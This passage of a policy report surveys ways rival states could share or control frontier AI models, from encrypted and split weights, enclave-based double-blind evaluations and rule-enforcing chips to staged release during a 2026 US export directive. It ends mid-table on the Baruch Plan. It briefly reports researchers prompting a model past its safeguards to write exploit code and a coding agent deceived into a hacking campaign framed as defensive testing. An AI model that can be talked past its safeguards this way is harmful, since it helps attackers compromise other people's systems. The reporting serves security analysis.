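All of these hardness figures are upper bounds, because hardness depends on the fastest possible retraining method and the researchers tried only a few. They thought much faster ones probably existed, and noted that a real attacker might also have seen earlier messages between the layers or slipped its own examples into the training data. Where they measured a hardness of 0.4, the true value could be much lower.

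Even if completing a split model reliably took 40% of the original training cost, that might not deter a state. Martic and colleagues suggest that the cost could be prohibitive if the original training took months or years. But for a model that cost $300 million to train, it would be $120 million, which is $180 million less than training the model from scratch. A government could easily pay that for sole control of a leading system.

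### Weights that nobody ever gathers

More recent work tries to prevent anyone from holding the whole model, starting from the beginning of training. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets a demanding goal. Many participants would train a model together and receive rights to use it in proportion to the computing they contributed, but no group of them could extract a working copy for less than the cost of training a new one. If this worked, it would solve a problem shared by key splitting, escrow and private inference, which is that the developer has a readable copy from before the sharing began.

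Even if a model's layers are split among many computers, one participant could collect them all by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, getting a different part each time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, developed at Pluralis Research, that regularly changes the parts so that those from different times no longer fit together.

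Suppose the first part of a model multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 2, for a total of 12. The first participant picks a random number, say 5, and multiplies its 6 by it to get 30. The second divides its 2 by 5 to get 0.4. Together they still multiply by 12, but somebody who combined the old 6 with the new 0.4 would multiply by 2.4. The real method uses random tables of numbers in place of the 5, and the participants discard these tables after each change.

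Long and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, performance was practically the same. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time and 10% to memory use. Training three sizes of GPT-2 with the changes took 1.6% longer and gave results as good as training without them. Multi-party computation adds far more overhead.

They also combined layers taken from the 1-billion-parameter model at different times. The result was no better than an untrained model, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train one from scratch. As with model splitting, this figure covers only the attacks they tried, and a better attack could need less computing. Long and colleagues identify an attack that would need very little if the attacker could observe the same input passing through the model at two different times, but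 they consider this impractical and easy to prevent.

The defence also depends on having many small participants. Their estimate of an attacker's chance of collecting a matching set over *T* changes is roughly

(*T* − 2) × (3*pR*)<sup>*S*</sup>,

where *p* is the attacker's fraction of the computers, *R* is the number of copies of each part and *S* is the number of parts. With 20 parts, four copies of each and an attacker who runs one computer in a hundred, 3*pR* is 0.12. Raised to the power of 20, that is a vanishingly small number, even over a million changes. But if three governments each ran a third of the computers, 3*pR* would be 4, and the formula would offer no protection at all. A government with that many machines might hold every part at once.

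The experiments simulated all the participants on a single machine, so they do not show how the method would perform over real networks. There is also little evidence that such projects would be economical. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of decentralised AI had focused on showing that large models could be trained this way, and had made too few rigorous cost comparisons with centralised training.

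If nobody can assemble the whole model, nobody can fully inspect it or easily switch it off. Long and colleagues warn that this would prevent some safety evaluations and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. Rival states would then have to settle again who makes those decisions.

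### Collusion, departures and useful answers

Members of a group can use their shares to run the model together, but they can also use them to rebuild it. Rebuilding it takes every party if the shares are additive, but only two parties in a typical three-party system. Having competing cloud companies run the servers would not prevent this if one government could give orders to two of them.

If every party's share is necessary, any party can permanently stop the model by withdrawing. Requiring fewer shares brings the same trade-off as it does for a split key. With model splitting, the remaining parties could train a replacement for the missing layers. Spare copies of those layers would make this unnecessary, but would also let whoever held them run the model without the absent party.

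A party can also leave while an answer is being computed. Under model splitting, Bob sees the result first and can withhold it. Multi-party computation can deliver shares of the answer to everyone, but the limits on fair exchange apply when half or more of the parties may cheat.

Slowness also affects the balance of power between the parties. If the developer has kept a readable copy, it can use the model thousands of times faster than the group can, and the others would have no control over that copy, only a veto over the slow version. Enclaves can run a hidden model with much less computation, but the parties then have to trust the chips.

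These methods protect the weights and the question, but somebody has to be able to read the answer. A state that received a working cyberattack or a better chip design could use it without seeing the weights, and could train its own model on the answers it collected. The other parties could refuse to take part in a calculation, but if the question was hidden from them, they would not know when to refuse. *FuseFSS* acknowledges that private inference makes misuse harder to monitor, and suggests controlling who has access, limiting how often they can ask, and checking answers when they are revealed. Checking answers would require rivals to let someone else read the answers they received.

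## Chips that enforce a shared agreement

An enclave, a sealed part of a processor, can also hide a model's weights while the model runs, and it is far faster than multi-party computation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown from using an enclave at less than 5%.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

Enclaves suit customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. The company could look at a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. An enclave guards against both:

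1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to make a private signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. Somebody who reads the memory from outside gets scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
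3. As the software loads, each layer takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints, and this signed statement is an attestation.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The customer also sends a random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
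5. If everything matches, the customer sends the data over an encrypted channel that ends inside that particular enclave.

A fingerprint is useful only if the customer knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to come from public source code that always compiles to exactly the same file, so that anyone can rebuild it and calculate the fingerprint. A single honest outsider who gets a different result can expose a substitution. Somebody still has to read the code, because a correct attestation doesn't prevent a leak if the software lets an administrator log in and copy the data. Customers have to take the lowest layers on trust because they are the chipmaker's own secret code.

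The company running the machine would normally need the chipmaker's help to cheat a customer. That may be enough to reassure a hospital. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese ministry using their chips in an American data centre might think it plausible that the chipmaker and the operator would collude.

In 2025 academic researchers published physical attacks on commercial enclaves, and Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. A government that kept a rival's sealed model on its own premises would have that access for years.

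### Testing a model without seeing it

An enclave can also protect two parties from each other. An evaluator may have test questions, for example about biological weapons, that it does not want a developer to read, while the developer does not want to hand over its weights. Both check the attestation and send in their secrets, and the agreed software releases only the result. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

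Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of one of its own models, and the institute used five rows of a public biology dataset in place of its confidential questions. The enclave hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. But Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, as Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, and the outside researcher could see the model's architecture.

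The researcher wrote the evaluation code using made-up versions of the model and the questions. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed the code and the rules on who would get the results, and both had to sign before the enclave would run anything. Only the researcher received the results. The enclave then shut down and erased whatever was left.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and the questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. Some of them wanted a check as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

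GPT-2 fits easily on one chip, but a large model needs many. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, running a large model on a cluster of enclaves would require software to schedule the work, track its progress and settle the computing costs. The timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. A developer with a real secret would also want to hide the model's architecture.

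In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which both sides had real secrets, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested the model with prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

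Google also wanted to protect the code that runs Gemini. Trask and colleagues describe a way for a party to hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. For Gemini, this would have meant rebuilding the code entirely from open-source components, which was too much work for the project. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that some of the code went unchecked. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the operating system from its source, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. A nonprofit on good terms with Google might accept this, but a rival government probably would not.

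The test with AVERI ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 13 such chips just to store the weights. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many machines as the next milestone.

Tests like these could help with the edit problem, because a government could find out how good a rival's model was before making concessions for it. The tests do not give the government lasting access, because whoever launches the enclave can turn it off. In these trials, the enclave shut down after the test.

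### A guard for every AI chip

An attestation reports what a chip is running now, but the chip's owner can run something else tomorrow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, in which AI chips could also enforce rules. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it.

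If somebody tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the secrets inside, including the key that signs attestations. The enclosure could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could set them off remotely.

Guarantee processors on many chips could together show that a developer used less than a certain amount of computing to train a model, without revealing the exact amount. They could also block large training runs unless the developer included agreed safety tests. Control over these rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

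As with model locking, the processors could also encrypt a model's weights from the start of training. Only approved chips could then read the weights, and the developer might never have a readable copy.

Rivals would have to trust the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw could give its designer control over everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest an open design process in which rivals justify each choice to one another. If two blocs could not manage that, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other.

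Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is technically feasible. They expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules.

### Rules that several governments have to sign

Aarne and Petrie work out how governments could share control of the rules. The factory would load the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, into every guarantee processor. In the basic design:

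- A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
- The rules expire after a set time, for example three months. A clock in the device keeps track, and a chip whose rules have expired stops working.
- If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

This deals with part of the commitment problem. A party that has pulled ahead cannot rewrite the rules on its own chips without its rivals' signatures. It can still leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors, but that takes time, during which the others could react.

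Rules expire so that a state can't put off an update to keep doing things that its rivals' stricter rules already forbid. But an expiry date makes a veto much more powerful. If every approver had to sign every extension, any of them could demand concessions by threatening to let all the chips lock. The threat would be worse from a state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, since its refusal to sign would lock only its rivals' chips.

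Letting any single approver extend the rules would remove that threat. It would also let a state publicly sign strict new rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if there are only three approvers, two of them can block an extension and make demands of the third.

One possible defence against double signing is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and blocks conflicting ones. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Chips could also attest to which rules they were running, but a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit and use them in a secret data centre.

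Unanimity stops one group of states from using the rules against another, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules can be. Under a *k*-of-*n* vote, a coalition could outvote a state and slow down the type of chip that state mainly uses, or try to force it to share its technology. Some governments would like forced sharing because it could help prevent one state from dominating, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

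Expired chips could fall back on permanent basic rules instead of locking. Small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could run models that the approvers had already accepted. A refusal to sign would then do less damage, but Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

### Ways to share a model through the chips

FlexHEG chips could prevent a developer from deploying a new model until the chips had confirmed that certain other parties had received it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party similar to an escrow provider. Either side could interrupt the transfer or dispute that it had happened, which brings back the problem of fair exchange. Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely agree to share models, perhaps at a market price, and enforce the obligation by other means. That would leave the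 commitment problem unsolved.

A developer could instead give another state a copy of its model, encrypted so that only particular flexHEG devices in that state could run it. The developer could not take the copy back, and the state could not remove the safeguards or pass the model on.

How long a sealed copy could keep running would depend on who signed the rules for the chips. If the developer's government and its allies could block an extension, they could shut down the chips that ran the copy. The permanent basic rules could prevent this by always allowing certain approved models to run.

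The chips could not always stop somebody from misusing a sealed copy. Aarne and Petrie point out that people look for software vulnerabilities both to fix their own systems and to attack other people's, and the chip cannot reliably distinguish the two.

States could also hold vetoes over each other's AI. In the simplest version, a state's chips would need regularly renewed licences from the other blocs, and any one bloc could shut down much of that state's AI computing by withholding its licences. A narrower veto would cover only the training of models more capable than any yet built, or major expansions in the use of existing models, but it would be harder to implement. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use their vetoes often. A lagging state could threaten a veto to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology, much as it could threaten sabotage, but with less risk of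 violence.

The leader might prefer to promise only not to develop technology that could undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie think this promise would be extremely hard to verify, because in the long run it could mean monitoring the leader's entire research system. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the lagging states would also have a much weaker bargaining position. They therefore have reason to press for shared access or a veto early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

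### Would breaking the agreement pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when two states would keep an agreement based on these chips. In the model, either state can cheat, for example by secretly training a forbidden model. Once the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both states race to develop AI.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning the race is worth *W*. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI. Let *q* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if it does not. Cheating does not pay as long as

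*W* × (1 − *q*) × *p* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most one and a half times as much as keeping the agreement, and that a race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The left-hand side is then at most 1.35*p*, so a state would need at least a 74% chance of winning before it had reason to cheat. They think flexHEG chips could expose cheating quickly enough to make such odds very unlikely.

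The result depends heavily on how much states want to win:

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*q*) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

Their figure of 1.5 for the value of winning is a judgement about how ambitious states are. A state content with its position would put it near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage could easily be near the top of that range, and would then cheat even if it thought it would probably lose. The 10% chance of catastrophe draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume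 that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than that.

They acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to its rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than it is in the model. If losing were worth 0.3 (an invented figure) instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to 68%.

A state that is already ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning and values victory 1.5 times as much as the agreement, joining is the better choice only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. The lagging state could make joining more attractive by offering concessions.

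Aarne and Petrie also compare agreements in which the chips enforce the rules with agreements in which the chips only report their activity. With reporting alone, states that detect cheating can respond immediately, because their own chips are unrestricted. If the chips enforce the rules and one state gets around them, its rivals remain restricted until they can do the same. They therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, although its collapse could set off a very fast race. This is a problem for shared access, because sealed copies and vetoes work only if the chips enforce rules.

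### One bad chip and a thousand

A state might try to plant weaknesses in the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing inspectors from each major bloc there, allocating finished chips to customers at random and examining about one device in 1,000 in great detail. If somebody slips *n* bad chips into production, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

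The chance of finding at least one bad chip is 0.1% if there is only one, about 10% for a batch of 100, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. These figures assume that examiners recognise every bad chip they examine.

Sampling therefore works much better against a state that wants thousands of doctored chips for training than against a thief who needs only one to extract a sealed model. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that the first enclosures would withstand an owner with unlimited access to the device, so they would add random inspections, and perhaps cameras that detect tampering without revealing what the chips compute.

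A stolen model could run on older chips that have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of these chips based on chipmakers' records, followed by inspections and some retrofitting. A few large companies own most of the relevant chips, so the census could probably find nearly all of them, but it could not rule out a secret government data centre. Powerful consumer graphics cards would probably be exempt, partly because recalling those already sold would be impractical. Aarne and Petrie accept these gaps because they expect the parties with the most computing power to stay ahead, though this is less reassuring if the older chips are running a stolen copy of the leading model.

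### A data centre that both sides watch

Rivals could make tampering much harder by jointly guarding the building that houses the machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and secure together. It would run sensitive computations without letting any of them see the data. Its main purpose would be to check whether a state was following agreed rules on AI:

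1. State A runs its AI in its own data centre, where State B has inspected the hardware. The equipment records fingerprints of the code and data that A uses, without revealing either.
2. A later sends the code and data to the neutral centre. The fingerprints show that they are the same files.
3. The neutral centre runs B's secret tests on them and releases only the result.

A's data centre could produce the fingerprints with enclaves on existing AI chips, or with new networking equipment that fingerprints the traffic between machines. Harack and colleagues think that rivals could design, build and deploy this equipment in as little as several months of focused work. It would not need the most advanced chips, so the rivals could make it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about adding new security features to AI chips, because new chips would take years to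 replace the old ones and nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it.

The two states could also control what left a data centre. Each state would supply a key to the equipment at the data centre's boundary, which would encrypt everything going out with both keys. Neither could then read a copied file without the other's help. But Harack and colleagues do not rely on the boundary alone. They warn that somebody inside could hide information in a file's timestamps or in the last digits of its numbers, which inspectors might dismiss as noise.

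The neutral data centre was still a proposal when Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025. They listed a realistic plan for building one among the research still needed, and thought it would take years to secure any civilian AI data centre against a serious attack by a capable state. By November 2026, enclaves had protected one of Google's lighter models from its evaluators, on a single chip in Google's own cloud. The US standards agency NIST has arranged to use OpenMined's software for AI evaluations.

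## Staged release of frontier models in 2026

In 2026, developers controlled who used their best models without needing special chips. In an approach called staged release, they ran the models on their own or their cloud partners' computers and gave access to one group of users after another. Government testers might come first, followed by trusted companies and finally the public. Users never receive the weights, so the developer can add safeguards between stages, delay a group's access, or withdraw access from everyone. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months, but it could not have taken back copies people had already downloaded.

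### The case for letting defenders in first

A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Repair usually takes longer, because defenders have to confirm that a flaw is real, write a correction, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attackers may well be faster. Early access lets defenders start repairs before attackers have the model.

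The value of that head start depends on how quickly they can fix flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a company's software. After a 30-day head start, a company that fixes 20 a day would have 400 left for attackers to find, and one that fixes five a day would have 850. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If they are right, a better model would only add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

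The argument also assumes that attackers have no comparable model in the meantime, whether from another developer or as a free download. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos model for digital espionage as well as cyber defence. A foreign government could reasonably see that as a head start for an attacker.

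### Project Glasswing and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The company reported that the model had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. At this point Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model, and gave them access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

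Mythos alarmed the White House. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described officials rushing to work out what the model could do and how far the government should step in. A day later, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updates to the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

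On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set out its own stages of release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide how capable a model had to be for the order to cover it. Developers of such models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days, before giving it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order also ruled out any compulsory licence or clearance for AI models, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes.

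### The worldwide withdrawal

A week after the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either version to any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this covered foreigners living in the United States and even the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so American customers lost access too. The two versions then came back at different times:

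| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, while other partners waited |

Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who consider this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Earlier controls applied to chips and weights, and a foreigner's use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export.

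Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, including some of its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Many of them could identify the same flaws, and all of them could write the same exploit code. This suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, though Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

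The government still had reasons for caution. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials were concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such models. Anthropic had already disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers got the agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security tests, and it then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 for a full attempt.

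Anthropic acknowledges that officials who heard about a new bypass had no agreed scale for judging how serious it was. They could reverse a mistaken shutdown but not a successful attack. The process was harder to defend than the decision itself, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence by the time it turned the models off. The company supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts.

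Two weeks later the department partly relented. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported that more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could have access to Mythos 5. The letter granting this access also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

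Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help them. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce and notes that the company was planning to go public under the threat of another shutdown.

### OpenAI and the approved partners

The US government delayed OpenAI's next model without issuing a directive. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying the full public release at the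 government's request and had shared its partners' details with the authorities.

By July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was now choosing which companies could use new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story, reports that Anthropic had previously made this choice through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases.

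In August the government finished the voluntary testing framework the June order had called for. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) notes that the framework's measures and reporting rules were still undisclosed. Developers were still formally free to refuse, but after June they knew the government could also issue a directive.

### Allies wait their turn

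Allied governments had no guarantee of access. Before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, European officials were pressing for access to Mythos, and EU institutions had openly demanded it. Stanciuc, citing a Politico report of 4 July, says only a few countries, including the UK, were initially allowed to evaluate the model. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. The French president had already warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Stanciuc expected the dispute to barely come up in the summit's official business.

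In one government test, Mythos had found flaws in classified US systems within hours. American officials therefore had good reason to repair their own networks before letting more people use the model, since each new user made misuse a little more likely. Allied governments had good reason to want the model quickly, so that they could find and repair the flaws their networks probably had.

Britain initially had better access than most countries. Its AI Security Institute had tested leading models before release under voluntary arrangements, and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. But in September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

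On 24 September Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

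The US government dropped the request less than three weeks later. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Telegraph broke the news on 11 October. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and was "very confident" of testing the latest models. When asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

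Even when testing access works, it only lets the institute measure a model's abilities and warn about its risks. It does not let British hospitals or power companies use the model to repair their own systems.

### Did early access help defenders?

Defenders have used these models to find flaws in operating systems, browsers and classified US networks. Narayan also said in October that two British pilot projects using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Some of those may prove harmless, and finding the others improves security only once they are fixed.

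One of the clearest successes came before Glasswing, in July 2025, when Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and it was fixed before they could exploit it. Woodward and Rogoyski also point to a US government contest that ended a month later, in which competing AI systems found and patched flaws in real open-source software without human help. An IBM study found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security saved more than two million dollars per breach on average, though they may also be better protected in other ways.

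These cases show that AI can help defenders, but they are much weaker evidence of the benefit of getting a particular model first. Measuring that benefit would require comparing organisations that had early access with similar ones that did not. Anthropic's own tests after the Amazon report suggest that, for simple flaws, defenders could have used a model already on sale.

Early access may also go to the organisations that need it least. More than 100 organisations received Mythos 5 in June, many of them Fortune 500 companies. Woodward and Rogoyski worry more about poorly funded organisations with old computer systems, which face better-equipped attackers but struggle to use AI to defend themselves. These organisations can still benefit if a large software company fixes a product they use and they install the update. But most successful break-ins exploit basic failings such as unpatched software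 and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a country short of money would get more protection from fixing those than from training its own model.

Staged release kept the version with fewer safeguards away from the general public. Anthropic was also able to cut off access to both versions on the day it received the order.

### Revocable access and negotiated guarantees

The same power made the models unreliable for everyone who depended on them. In June, businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to stop mid-task. Those using it through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because Anthropic was the party that had to comply. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts. They add that the government had published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exceptions for allies.

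They propose that governments negotiate assurances like those they already have for energy and defence supplies. A country that produces leading models would publish its criteria for restricting them, consult its allies in advance, exempt them from some restrictions and offer remedies if it cut them off. Cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to attacks could keep their access even when other users lost it. Some countries have bargaining power, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, and Taiwan, where TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. Others may have to make political concessions, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

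The party making such a guarantee could still break it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Written rules can also be withdrawn. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to AI technology. The next administration cancelled it in May, before its main obligations took effect.

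June 2026 may have been an aberration. Access came back within weeks, and American developers have reason to resist restrictions because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though they accept that they are generalising from a single case. The September request, which came a month later, supports their argument. Its quick withdrawal suggests that pressure from an ally can also work.

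Staging is therefore a weak basis for sharing AI between parties that do not trust each other. One side set the sequence of access and changed it within days or weeks. Those still waiting had no right to the next stage and no date for it. The June order did not oblige developers to take part, and no treaty obliged the US government to give anyone access. China was not included in any stage, so staging did not reassure it about an American head start, and up to 30 days of exclusive access for US agencies would, if anything, lengthen that head start.

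Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without leading developers to prepare to lose access. They recommend that organisations there use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep a downloadable model as a fallback. A withdrawal would then weaken their defences without removing them. A US national security memorandum from June 2026 similarly advises American agencies to use several suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski want the fallback's weights stored at home, because China could restrict its future models and the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones. Organisations would also need enough hardware to run the fallback. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips.

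## Agreements between states on who gives up what first

No treaty required the US government to follow a set sequence when it decided who could use new AI models in 2026. States could write a sequence of concessions into a treaty, but they would first have to agree on who concedes first. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this for atomic weapons in 1946, when only the United States had them.

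### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would run all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American concessions come last. Once the controls were working and states had agreed on punishments for cheating, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the authority its production know-how. Baruch also wanted to stop the five great powers from using their UN vetoes to protect a state that broke the rules. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

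The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a treaty of his own, which survives as the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It reversed the order:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
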